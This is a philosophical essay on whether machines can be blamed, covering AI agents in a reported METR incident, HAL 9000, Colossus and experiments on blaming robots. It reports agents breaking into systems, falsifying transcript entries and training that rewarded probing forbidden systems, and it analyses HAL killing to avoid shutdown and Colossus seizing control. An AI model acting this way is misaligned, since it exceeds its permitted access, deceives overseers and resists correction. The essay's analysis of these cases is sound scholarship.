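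The agents also had something like plans. They divided up the work, passed on notes when their time was running out, and waited when another agent asked them to. One promised to try an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay. When another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it wrote that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead, though METR isn't certain that it went ahead. Still, this looks a lot like the commitment that Keshet says models lack. It also complicates Fenoglio's account, since one agent was holding another to a promise with no human involved. Keshet and Fenoglio could answer that the agents were reproducing the way people talk about promises. That may be true, but the talk seems to have affected what the agents did next.

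The best evidence that a system has beliefs is that it acts on a mistaken one. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly took something they had read to apply to them. The facts about the test don't explain the attack, since no scorer was checking how the agents got the flag. Nothing the dispensing card does needs this kind of explanation.

The evidence that they understood the attack was wrong is weaker. They could call it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Perhaps they were repeating a label, or perhaps they understood the point and gave it little weight. There is the same dispute about psychopaths. In one exception, while most of the agents were breaking into a company, one asked the others whether it could send a researcher a polite email requesting access to some data. Another said no because this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the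 idea. The first agent responded to a moral reason, at least in the sense that the reason changed what it did.

All of this depends on transcripts. METR had too many to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that they misled it. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries falsified by agents, although the cases METR found were small tests. And as Claude's addition shows, a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. The agents' written reasoning is still only output, but it is better evidence than an apology to a widow because it came before the act and was part of the input for the next step.

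A lookup table could have produced every word of the agents' transcripts. Some transcripts run to millions of tokens, and a table for inputs of just one million would need about 10^4,700,000 rows. If someone had such a table, it would make the same promises, act on the same mistake about the scorer, and refuse the same email. Changing its input wouldn't expose it, because it would have a row for the changed input too. To tell it apart from a model, researchers would have to alter something inside it, as Anthropic's researchers did with a model's representation of Texas, and see whether many answers changed together. METR could not do this with the main model behind the attack, because it could not even query that model. The claim that these agents had goals and beliefs therefore rests on their behaviour, on the argument that a table would be impossibly large, and on what researchers have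 seen inside other models.

The table would also change who is to blame. If Block's team had written it, someone on the team would have composed each step of the attack, and we could ask them why. Nobody at OpenAI composed the attack. OpenAI reported that during training, models sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which made them more likely to do it again. The people who set up that training are more like a pharmacist who keeps using a method that has already produced some dangerous doses than one who writes 40 on purpose. How much blame they deserve depends on how much they had noticed by July.

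## What HAL and Colossus do, and whether they are to blame

Fictional machines are useful for testing judgements about blame because a novelist can tell readers what a machine wants. The people who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face had to infer from transcripts what the agents wanted. Two well-known fictional machines are HAL 9000, from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name (both 1968), and Colossus, from D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). Both machines kill people and can discuss what they are doing.

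### HAL's orders

In the film, HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the men test the part and find nothing wrong. HAL insists that no computer of its kind has ever made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

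When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL uses a pod to kill him. Bowman goes after him in another pod, and while he is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. He gets in through an emergency airlock and removes the modules of HAL's mind one at a time. HAL pleads with him, says it is afraid, and finally sings "Daisy Bell". A recorded message then tells Bowman the real purpose of the mission, which HAL had known all along.

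The film never explains why HAL does this. Joseph Gelmis notes in *The Film Director as Superstar* that it originally had a narrator, whom Kubrick gradually cut, while the novel is literal and explicit. HAL might have made an honest mistake about the antenna and then killed to avoid disconnection, or it might have lied about the antenna from the start. According to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?*, Kubrick said in 1969 that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it couldn't accept evidence that it was fallible.

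Clarke's novel offers a different explanation. HAL's basic purpose is to give people accurate and complete information, but its superiors on Earth have ordered it not to tell Bowman and Poole that their mission is to look for whoever buried an object on the Moon. The deception makes HAL feel something like guilt, and it begins to make mistakes. Clarke hints that HAL reports a fault in the antenna because it wants to break the link with Earth, where people monitor its performance, though it would never admit this to itself.

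LitCharts' *2001* points out that HAL might have coped even so if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL has never slept and doesn't know that a mind can wake up again, so it takes disconnection to mean death. It crushes Poole with a pod. When Bowman starts to wake the three remaining crew members, HAL opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship, which kills them. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter.

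In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts it and traces the breakdown to two conflicting instructions. HAL had to report information without concealing any, and it had to keep a secret from the crew. If the crew were dead, it could obey both. Later, when the crew of a second ship must escape danger, HAL helps them even though Chandra has told it that Discovery will be destroyed as a result.

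How much HAL is to blame depends on which explanation we accept. Kubrick's makes it resemble a pharmacist who kills a colleague for discovering her mistake. Clarke's makes it more like an employee who breaks down under impossible orders from his superiors. Most people would blame the pharmacist more, and would probably put some of the blame for the employee's actions on his superiors. In the novel of *2010*, the order to keep the secret came from Heywood Floyd, the official responsible for the mission. The 1984 film clears him and attributes the order to the White House.

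### Why Dennett thinks HAL could be guilty

Dennett argues in "Did HAL Commit Murder?" that before we could blame Deep Blue as we blame people, it would have to act beyond chess, in a world where it could hurt or help someone. There it would have to make sense of many sights and sounds while managing many projects in real time. It would therefore need to monitor its own thinking for bad habits, dead ends and oversights. That takes higher-order intentionality, which here means having beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. A machine with this ability could criticise itself, and so others could teach it.

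In a 1996 draft, Dennett says that moral responsibility requires this ability, and he credits the claim to a paper he had published twenty years earlier. But his argument about resources shows only that a machine would need it to cope. A better reason for the claim is that something unable to think about its own desires can't ask whether it should act on them. A dog that wants the food on the table can be afraid to take it, but presumably it can't wish it were less greedy. The nephew could have noticed how much he wanted his uncle's house and been ashamed of it.

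HAL seems to meet the condition. When it says it doesn't think it has seen anything quite like this before, it is noticing that something is new, not just reacting to it. Dennett thinks this requires a more elaborate kind of memory than conditioning does. HAL also says it can't rid itself of a suspicion that there are odd things about the mission, and it finds certain stories hard to put out of its mind. These are thoughts about its own thoughts, and they seem to hinder it.

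HAL already knows the secret, so it may be feigning the suspicion to sound Bowman out. That would still support Dennett's conclusion, since to deceive Bowman, HAL must have beliefs about what Bowman believes. Dennett treats the ability to deceive oneself and others as part of what comes with higher-order intentionality. His example is HAL's assurance, as Bowman prepares to disconnect it, that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, which HAL could say insincerely only if it were also able to mean it.

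HAL also needs to know something about human life. Dennett lists seven ways HAL might have come to exist, from a man hiding behind the control panel to Clarke's version, in which programmers supply some knowledge and HAL learns the rest in an "electronic childhood" lasting weeks. He would bet on a robot that first grows up among people, because writing out all that knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. HAL must have some understanding or empathy, and needs a body only as a practical means of developing it. Dennett sets the standard for understanding low, because we don't excuse sexist men for being unable to see women as people.

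### Three possible defences

Dennett then considers whether HAL could escape blame as a human defendant might.

One defence of HAL is insanity. In the film, an interviewer asks about HAL's feelings, and Bowman answers that it acts as though it had genuine emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether it does. Dennett describes two kinds of machine that could behave this way. One adds stock expressions of feeling to its conversation at suitable moments. The other has internal states with some of the functions of emotions, such as shifting its attention or changing its priorities. Research on brain damage suggests that people need emotions to make practical decisions quickly, so there would be good reasons to build HAL the second way. But then it could also have something like an emotional breakdown, caused by either a blown fuse or the strain of the mission. Dennett thinks either diagnosis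 should reduce HAL's responsibility.

This defence fits Clarke's novel well. It is harder to assess in the film, where HAL stays calm and plans carefully. HAL waits until Poole is outside the ship to kill him, then kills the hibernating crew once Bowman has left too. A deluded person can also plan carefully, so this doesn't rule out insanity, but we would want some evidence of the delusion.

Another defence is that HAL was brainwashed. According to Clarke, people trained HAL for its mission, and training can go so far that someone no longer thinks for himself. Dennett takes thinking for oneself to mean being open to reasons and new evidence, which is close to Fischer and Ravizza's test. The only sign he finds that HAL has lost this ability is its mistake about the antenna, and he gives that little weight. HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and heuristic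 programs save time by taking chances, so they must sometimes be wrong. Dennett considers the claim that HAL is incapable of error the weakest point in Clarke's story, and quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

But HAL's response to the mistake is better evidence than the mistake. When shown a part that works perfectly, HAL cites the record of the 9000 series. If someone has trained HAL to rule out in advance that it could be wrong, then it is closed to evidence on this subject in just the way Dennett describes. Still, this would excuse a false report much more readily than four killings. HAL could be certain that it was right about the antenna and still see that Poole had done nothing to deserve death.

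The last defence is duress, which Dennett combines with self-defence. The defendant acts rationally, because the alternative is his own destruction. Speaking as HAL's lawyer, Dennett argues that Bowman committed assault but not murder when he disconnected HAL, because he removed its memory without smashing it and someone could put it back. But HAL may not have known that it could recover. If so, its ignorance may be excusable, and we might blame the people who trained it for never explaining this. Dennett adds that if HAL believed its disconnection would endanger the whole mission, it faced the same dilemma as a person who values a cause above everything else.

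Self-defence might excuse killing Poole, who had agreed with Bowman that they might have to disconnect HAL. It doesn't excuse killing the three sleeping astronauts, who threatened nobody. In the novel, HAL could at least fear that they would help Bowman once they woke up, but in the film it kills them while they are still unconscious. Devotion to the mission doesn't seem to be much of an excuse either. If a human captain killed his sleeping crew because he thought the voyage mattered more than their lives, we would understand his reasons and still blame him. Dennett leaves the verdict to the jury, which I think should convict HAL if it was sane and has the mind he describes.

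### Whether HAL is amoral

Other readers deny that HAL is a moral agent. K. J. Khan argues in Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026) that HAL has only a "reward function", to complete its mission at all costs. She compares it to a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The program was supposed to win races, but it learned to score more points by crashing into other boats. In the same way, HAL found that it wouldn't have to lie to the crew if they were dead. Mind Matters (2026) also prefers to see HAL as a robot that ranks conflicting orders, arguing that a toaster can't form a conscience.

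Christopher L. Bennett, a reader of Reactor, objected that Khan had ignored much of the novel. Clarke writes of HAL's guilt and integrity, and of a conscience it can no longer fully obey. Bennett argued that an amoral machine would have no trouble lying. Khan accepted that HAL has some kind of moral compass but replied that it can't extend its morality beyond its programming. Concealing the truth distresses HAL, but it has no qualms about killing the crew.

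That is a fair description of the novel, but it may not support her conclusion. Khan says HAL's behaviour would be evil in a human but not in HAL, because HAL isn't truly a moral agent. Yet the doctor who thinks foreign patients' pain matters less also fails to extend his morality, and we blame him for it. If HAL is different, it must be because it couldn't have understood why killing is worse than lying. The novel gives some reason to think it could have. HAL dreads disconnection because it believes it will never wake up, and it kills people who really won't, so it has all the information it needs to understand why killing is worse.

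Perhaps the amoral reading fits the film better, since the film contains nothing about guilt. Kubrick didn't intend that reading, though a director's intentions don't settle what a film shows. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* reports that he told Gelmis the film was meant to convey a world of machines with "the same emotional potentialities" as people.

### Colossus and its builder

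Colossus doesn't break down and never seems to feel guilty. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with Colossus, which it calls emotionless and arrogant.

Charles Forbin has built Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains to control America's nuclear missiles. Nobody can get in to interfere with it. In the film, soon after the President calls it the perfect defence system, Colossus announces that there is another system. The other system is Guardian, a Soviet machine with the same job. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The machines start with simple sums and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow, so the two leaders cut the link.

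The machines demand it back. According to RetroZap's *Colossus*, the scientists think that they are bluffing. Colossus then launches a missile at a Soviet oil field, and Guardian launches one at Texas. The governments restore the link in time for Colossus to intercept the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. (In the novel, the machines destroy both missiles, and the explosions still kill thousands.)

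After this, the machines kill to force people to obey. They threaten Moscow to make Soviet agents kill Guardian's creator, Dr Kuprin. When some of Forbin's programmers try to overload Colossus, it has them shot. The two governments secretly begin to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, but Colossus has been watching. It detonates two missiles and kills thousands more, explaining that people must learn not to interfere. In the novel, it detonates a warhead that has been tampered with in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

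Finally, Colossus announces that it will rule the world. It offers people a choice between peace with plenty and "the peace of unburied dead". It tells Forbin that it will raise humanity to new heights and that he will come to love Colossus. He answers "Never!" in the film, but the novel ends with "Never?"

Colossus prevents war, as its makers intended, but it ignores their commands, so it could be malfunctioning. The University of Sydney's *colossus 1970* (2022) treats peace as Colossus's goal and its survival as a means to that goal. Its makers wanted it to protect their country and keep taking orders, but they didn't build that standard into it. Colossus's killings are failures only by that standard, unlike the fatal row on the dispensing card.

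Colossus's methods also largely follow from its design. A nuclear deterrent works by threatening to kill enormous numbers of people unless their government does as it is told, and the threat has to be believed. Colossus threatens Washington in the way Washington wanted it to threaten Moscow. This doesn't excuse Colossus, but it makes its makers' surprise less convincing.

Colossus probably has fewer excuses than HAL. It would have had no reason to launch the first missile if the link had been coming back anyway, so by the test with Bob's garage, it intends to restore the link. At the very least it kills the people in the town knowingly, and it has the programmers killed on purpose. It isn't confused, and nobody has given it contradictory orders. Forbin's team does try to disable it, but only after it has fired on the oil field. It also offers a moral argument, that people will be better off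 under its rule. A human dictator who made this argument would be culpable if he was wrong, even if he was sincere.

Colossus's best defence is that it didn't choose its goal and perhaps can't question it. But it had to work out for itself that killing Kuprin would serve the goal of preventing war, and it could presumably have tried persuasion for longer. If it can think about its goal only in terms of how to achieve it, though, it may lack the higher-order desires that Dennett requires. The story leaves this unclear because Colossus says very little about what it wants, though it talks a great deal about what people should want.

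Forbin never wanted anyone to die. In the novel, he doubts whether a machine should have absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden and dismisses his concerns. Forbin also agrees to the link with Guardian, because it seems compatible with defending the country. He couldn't have predicted the attack on the oil field, but he knew that the machine would control enough weapons to destroy cities and that nobody could stop it if anything went wrong. Like the seller of the random dosing card, he can be to blame without having known which people it would kill. His doubts make him more to blame, because they show he was aware of the risk when he handed the machine over. The President is at least as much to blame, because he made the decision after hearing the warning.

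Forbin is harder to blame for the deaths that follow the sabotage. He knew by then how Colossus punished disobedience, and he still put other people's lives at great risk. But he was trying to free everyone from a machine that had already killed thousands. His part in the sabotage seems defensible, unlike his part in building Colossus.

### Beside Block's machine

Both machines differ from Block's conversational lookup table in ways that matter for blame, provided we take the stories at their word.

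| | HAL | Colossus | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | To complete the mission and, in the novel, to tell the truth | To prevent war and stay in control | None of its own, if Block is right |
| Plans | Waits until the crew are apart before it strikes | Lets the sabotage continue while it watches | The team has already worked out every reply |
| Understanding of harm | Dreads its own end but seems unmoved by the crew's | Knows that people fear death and uses the fear | Can describe harm but understands nothing |
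| Giving reasons | Cites the importance of the mission | Argues that its rule will benefit humanity | Types reasons that the team wrote |

Colossus's threats are the clearest evidence that it understands harm. A threat works only on people who don't want it carried out, so a machine that chooses its threats well must know what people want to avoid. This may be no more than a psychopath knows, but it is far more than the dispensing card contains.

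It is hard to tell from the outside whether a machine acts on the reasons it gives. Block's machine could give HAL's reasons word for word and, if it controlled a robot, do what HAL does. We believe that HAL acts on its reasons because Clarke narrates its thoughts in the novel. The film never does this, so its viewers have to judge from what HAL says and does.

### HAL as a lookup table

Suppose that everything HAL says and does comes from a table. (This thought experiment is not from Clarke, Kubrick or Dennett.) Each row contains one possible record of everything the ship's cameras, microphones and instruments have registered since the voyage began, followed by a sentence to speak or a movement to make. The table would be too big to fit in the universe, but suppose it fits in Discovery. The film would look exactly the same. HAL would still read lips, kill Poole, refuse to open the doors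 and sing "Daisy Bell".

If Block is right about his machine, this HAL isn't guilty of murder. When Bowman and Poole talk in the pod, the movements of their lips lead to another row in the table, and some rows later there is an instruction to move a pod towards Poole. The instruction was there before the ship left Earth. HAL doesn't learn of their plan and decide to stop them, and it never wanted to complete the mission or considered whether Poole's life mattered more.

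A HAL with a mind might have an excuse or a claim to diminished responsibility, but these defences don't apply to a lookup table. The table can't have gone insane, because it never had a mind. Its order to keep the secret can't conflict with its duty to tell the truth, because each row has only one output. It can't plead duress, because it feared nothing. It doesn't need any of these defences, because it is exempt from blame, like the dispensing card.

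Dennett's evidence now looks weaker too. He infers from HAL's remark about novelty that its memory must have a certain organisation, but the table makes the same remark without having noticed anything. He could correctly reply that the remark is still good evidence on any real ship, where a table of that size is impossible, and Bowman would be right to assume that he was dealing with more than a table. But the inference then depends partly on the table being impossible, whereas HAL's lines had seemed to be enough by themselves.

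If HAL is a lookup table, Bowman also no longer has to wonder whether it has feelings. Its "I'm afraid" is a stock expression, as in the first of Dennett's two machines, so Bowman isn't assaulting anyone when he disconnects it. He would be justified in disconnecting HAL whether or not it had feelings, because it is equally dangerous. Poole and the others are dead either way, and the people who sent HAL on the mission may be just as liable.

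Who is to blame for the deaths would depend on where the table came from. If a team wrote it by hand, someone wrote the row that kills Poole. That person is like a man who sets a spring gun to shoot anyone who opens a door. He may hope that nobody opens it, but he intends the gun to fire if somebody does. Writing the row isn't a crime by itself, though. Someone wrote HAL's lines for the film and the actor Douglas Rain recorded them, and neither did anything wrong, because nobody connected the script to a real spaceship.

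If a compiler like McDermott's made the table from a working model of HAL, the murderous intention may have been the model's, though perhaps the model didn't know that anyone would use its decision on a real crew. If McDermott is right that the table has whatever mental states the model had, the table is as guilty as the HAL that Dennett describes and has the same excuses.

The same change would make Forbin's position much worse. He built a machine that worked out its own threats, and he is to blame for giving it power that nobody could take back. If Colossus were a table and he had written its rows himself, he would have composed the order to fire on the oil field and the speech about unburied dead, and he could not claim that the machine had surprised him.

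## How people blame machines in experiments

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people with no background in philosophy judge machines that do harm. Participants usually read a short story and rate the characters in it, but in one well-known study the machine wronged the participants themselves.

### Robovie and the vending machine

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. As Time describes it, each student had two minutes to find seven items in a scavenger hunt, with Robovie as the judge and $20 as the prize. The researchers had rigged the game so that Robovie would announce that the student had not found all seven items, however well the student did. If the student objected, Robovie gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I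 never make mistakes like that."

Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that 26 of the 40 students (65%) said in interviews that it was to blame, at least to a certain degree. With so few people, the true share among students could be from about 50% to 80%, even if the 40 were a random sample. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* adds that the students thought Robovie less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

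A vending machine works much like the dispensing card, pairing each code with a shelf and dropping whatever is there. Robovie could hold a conversation, which probably explains why the students rated it higher than a vending machine. But the researchers had chosen Robovie's verdict, so it was like a card with the same entry in every row, and its verdict depended on the facts even less than a vending machine's output does.

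The students didn't know this when they argued with Robovie. If they had, they would presumably have blamed the researchers. The study therefore suggests that people will blame a machine for an answer that somebody else fixed in advance, at least if they can't see that it was fixed.

### Jarvis and the potato field

Perhaps the students blamed Robovie because it seemed to have a mind. Psychologists call it "mind perception" when people attribute a mind to something, whether or not it has one. People seem to judge minds separately on agency, which includes planning and self-control, and on experience, which includes pain and pleasure. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes a survey in which 2,399 people rated a social robot above a chimpanzee, a dog and a baby on self-control, planning and thought, which all belong to agency. A baby is roughly the opposite, since it plans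 very little but obviously feels pain.

If people blame machines just because the machines appear to have agency, their view is closer to Semler's than to that of Véliz, who thinks a moral agent must be able to feel.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute guilty states of mind to a robot. Each of their 513 US participants read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". In half of the versions, Jarvis knows that the fertiliser pollutes. The weather also varies. In half of the versions, a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, and in the other half, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody falls ill. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong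 the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered by far the most. Participants thought the action was about equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot did it. They generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two, but if it knew, its average blame was still above the midpoint of the scale. They attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee. On average, they didn't think any of the three wanted to pollute the water. In the Model Penal Code's terms, they saw something like knowledge or recklessness in the robot, but not purpose.

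Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people want a human to answer for the harm when there are victims, so they are less willing to settle for blaming a machine. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Earlier work on self-driving cars also suggests the opposite. In a study by Joo-Wha Hong, people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and the difference grew with the amount of harm.

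### Whether they meant it literally

People often take Dennett's intentional stance without meaning it literally, as when they say a car with a flashing indicator "wants" to change lanes. Stuart and Kneer considered two ways this habit might lead people to blame robots. People might blame the robot without thinking, in which case they should back down when asked what they meant. Or they might really come to believe that the robot knows things.

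To test whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and asked them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, that it "knew" this (in quotation marks), that it had information about this, and that it was aware of this. If people had been speaking figuratively about the robot, they should have preferred the statement with quotation marks or the one about information for the robot, but not for the employee. Participants showed no significant preference of this kind, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people do mean it literally.

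This conclusion seems too strong. Half of the participants had read in the story that "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement may show only that they had read it carefully. They had also rated the plain statement that Jarvis knew on the previous screen, so backing down would have meant contradicting themselves. The four statements are also compatible, since someone who thinks that a robot "knows" things only as a thermostat does could agree with all of them. It would have been more revealing to describe what the robot detected and did, without mentioning knowledge, and ask participants to choose the best description.

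### The pilot and the general

In "Killer Robots", Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen tested this claim in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a story based on Sparrow's example. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, while the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system described as "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

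Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but its average rating for moral responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 7, was still above the midpoint in the United States and Germany and close to the midpoint in Japan. Participants probably weren't just confusing moral with causal responsibility, because each question about moral responsibility came straight after one about causal responsibility, and the average answers differed.

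Kneer and Christen also say that people partly clear the humans who work with such a system. This is true only in comparison with Woods, the human pilot. Participants held General Smith less responsible for sending EMEX2 than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself, but they held Smith more responsible when he sent EMEX2 than when he sent Woods.

The average rating for the pilot and the general together was about the same in both versions, although participants rated the two separately and could have given both the lowest score. Kneer and Christen take this to support Danaher's claim that people want to hold somebody responsible even if nobody deserves it. The result fits that claim, but it also fits the view that General Smith deserves a good deal of blame for sending a machine that can make its own decisions. Kneer and Christen also didn't ask participants whether they wanted him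 punished, and in their 2023 draft they concede that the evidence on whether people are natural retributivists is mixed.

### Mock jurors

When experiments measure blame on a separate scale for each party, participants can blame everyone as much as they like. A jury dividing fault in a negligence case usually has to make the shares add up to 100%, and it can't give any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the share that jurors would have given to the machine.

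They started from the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues developed. According to the model, people who are deciding how much to blame someone work through a series of questions:

1. Did she cause the harm? If not, they don't blame her.
2. Did she cause it intentionally?
3. If so, what were her reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame.
4. If not, should she have prevented it, and could she have? The blame is greatest if the answer to both is yes.

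The pharmacist who wrote 40 by mistake could and should have prevented the death, so the model predicts a fair amount of blame. The dispensing card also caused the death, but it had no duty or ability to prevent it. Someone who follows these steps carefully will therefore blame the card very little, if at all.

Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors yes-or-no questions about each person or company in a case, and used the answers in the model to predict who would get more of the fault. Among those who had contributed to the harm unintentionally, the party the model ranked higher got at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. So the model predicts who gets more blame better than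 it predicts how much they get. This test left out the AI system. Stuart and Kneer mention an earlier study in which people justified blaming robots by citing the robots' thoughts, intentions and ability to choose, just as they did for humans.

The 199 participants, all in the United States, first learned what counts as fault in law, then each judged two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a server, and the victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor used an AI system that leaked an author's manuscript. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system.

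Of the 190 who passed the reading checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. This was more common in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of answers) than in the two where it hadn't (10% and 16%). One juror gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data, because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but remarked that it could only do what the company's settings allowed, which would also fit a lookup table.

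Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors who had given identical answers in the manuscript case now gave quite different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
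| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the machine's whole share of the blame to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions as before. The third gave the victim and the user much more blame and reduced the company's share.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the machine, some of the machine's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors like the second one, who only scaled up their earlier answers. Counting only answers that gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share, the figure falls to 27%. Even this may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds about the victim on a second reading, and no comparison group judged the case twice with the machine still available.

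When the machine is taken off the list of parties jurors can blame, it isn't obvious who should get its share. A juror who thinks the machine only did what the company allowed has a good reason to give that share to the company, but one who thinks the machine acted on its own lacks this reason and may have to invent one. Neither has any reason to think that taking the machine off the list made the victim more careless.

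In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would determine the damages. Most of them were shown a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies the victim all compensation if half or more of the fault is his. Few answers crossed the threshold (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 for people who learned only gradual rules). But one juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for all the damages. A juror's percentages may therefore sometimes reflect who she thinks should pay as well as who was at fault.

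Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants how far they attributed agency and experience to the AI systems they used in daily life. Both ratings correlated only weakly with how much participants blamed the machine (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience). This is only weak evidence against the idea that people blame machines that seem to have minds, because participants rated the systems they used rather than those in the cases. Also, two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation that could correlate with blame.

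### Telling people how the machine works

Participants in these studies were never told that a machine was only looking up stored answers. The closest is an experiment by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti, in which some participants received information about the algorithm of an AI system that had caused harm. According to Stuart and Kneer, these participants attributed more of a mind to the system and blamed it more. This may be because explanations of algorithms often list what the system "considers" before it "decides", which makes it sound more like a person. An explanation such as "it finds the matching row and prints the number" might well have the opposite effect.

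Other experiments have varied how capable or how human a machine seems. Stuart and Kneer found in earlier work that people blamed an AI system more when they thought it was more sophisticated. In another study they describe, people blamed a robot more if it seemed to fail for lack of effort than if it seemed to lack the ability. Malle's group asked about a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. People blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for refusing to make the sacrifice, and put more blame on machines that looked less human.

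The dispensing card would make a simple test. Participants would all read about the same patient and the same fatal dose. One group would learn that the hospital's machine looked the dose up in a list, another that it worked the dose out by a fixed rule, and a third that it had learned from the records of earlier patients. A fourth would not learn how it worked. Everyone would then say how much they blamed the machine, the pharmacist and the hospital. If people who knew about the list blamed the machine as much as the other groups did, their blame could hardly depend on a belief that the machine had thought about the dose.

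A machine that talks would be a better test of Block's example. The researchers could repeat the scavenger hunt, let each student argue with Robovie, and ask how much the student blamed it. The researchers could then explain that Robovie had given everyone the same verdict, and ask again. Many students would probably withdraw most of their blame, though this is untested.

### What popular judgements can show

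Suppose 65% of people blamed the dispensing card even after reading all eight rows. This would be an interesting fact about people, but it would not change the card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the study of how people ordinarily attribute responsibility from the study of the actual mechanisms of mind and agency. The experiments belong to the first, and whether the card knew anything is a question for the second.

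The experiments can still refute what philosophers say about ordinary people. Sparrow, for example, remarked that we baulk at blaming robots, but the participants in three countries mostly didn't. If many competent speakers blame robots, it is also harder to argue that doing so misuses the word "blame". But competent speakers can use a word as they understand it and still be wrong about the thing they apply it to, as people were when they called whales fish.

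Participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution and that EMEX2 could make its own decisions, so their answers suggest only that they would blame a robot if it knew what it was doing and decided to do it. Dennett says something similar about HAL. Someone who exempts the dispensing card from all blame can agree, because the card doesn't know or decide anything. So the results give hardly any support to the view that a lookup table could be culpable.

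We also don't know what else participants assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a program that learns to play *Space Invaders*. The program adjusts its moves to the circumstances and in some sense knows which moves work, yet it would be very odd to praise it for saving the Earth's cities. It has no long-term projects and no sense of right and wrong, and it is presumably not conscious. Some participants may have imagined that Jarvis had all of these traits, and others may have thought that the traits didn't matter.

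A participant who gives Jarvis a rating of 5 out of 7 might resent it, but might also mean only that it did its job badly and that someone should switch it off. The students who met Robovie provide better evidence of resentment, although there were only 40 of them. They quarrelled with it, which Strawson thought people can't do with something they see only as a thing to manage or repair. They seem to have treated Robovie as a fit target of resentment, at least for a few minutes. But its verdict was fixed before they arrived, so their resentment was a mistake.

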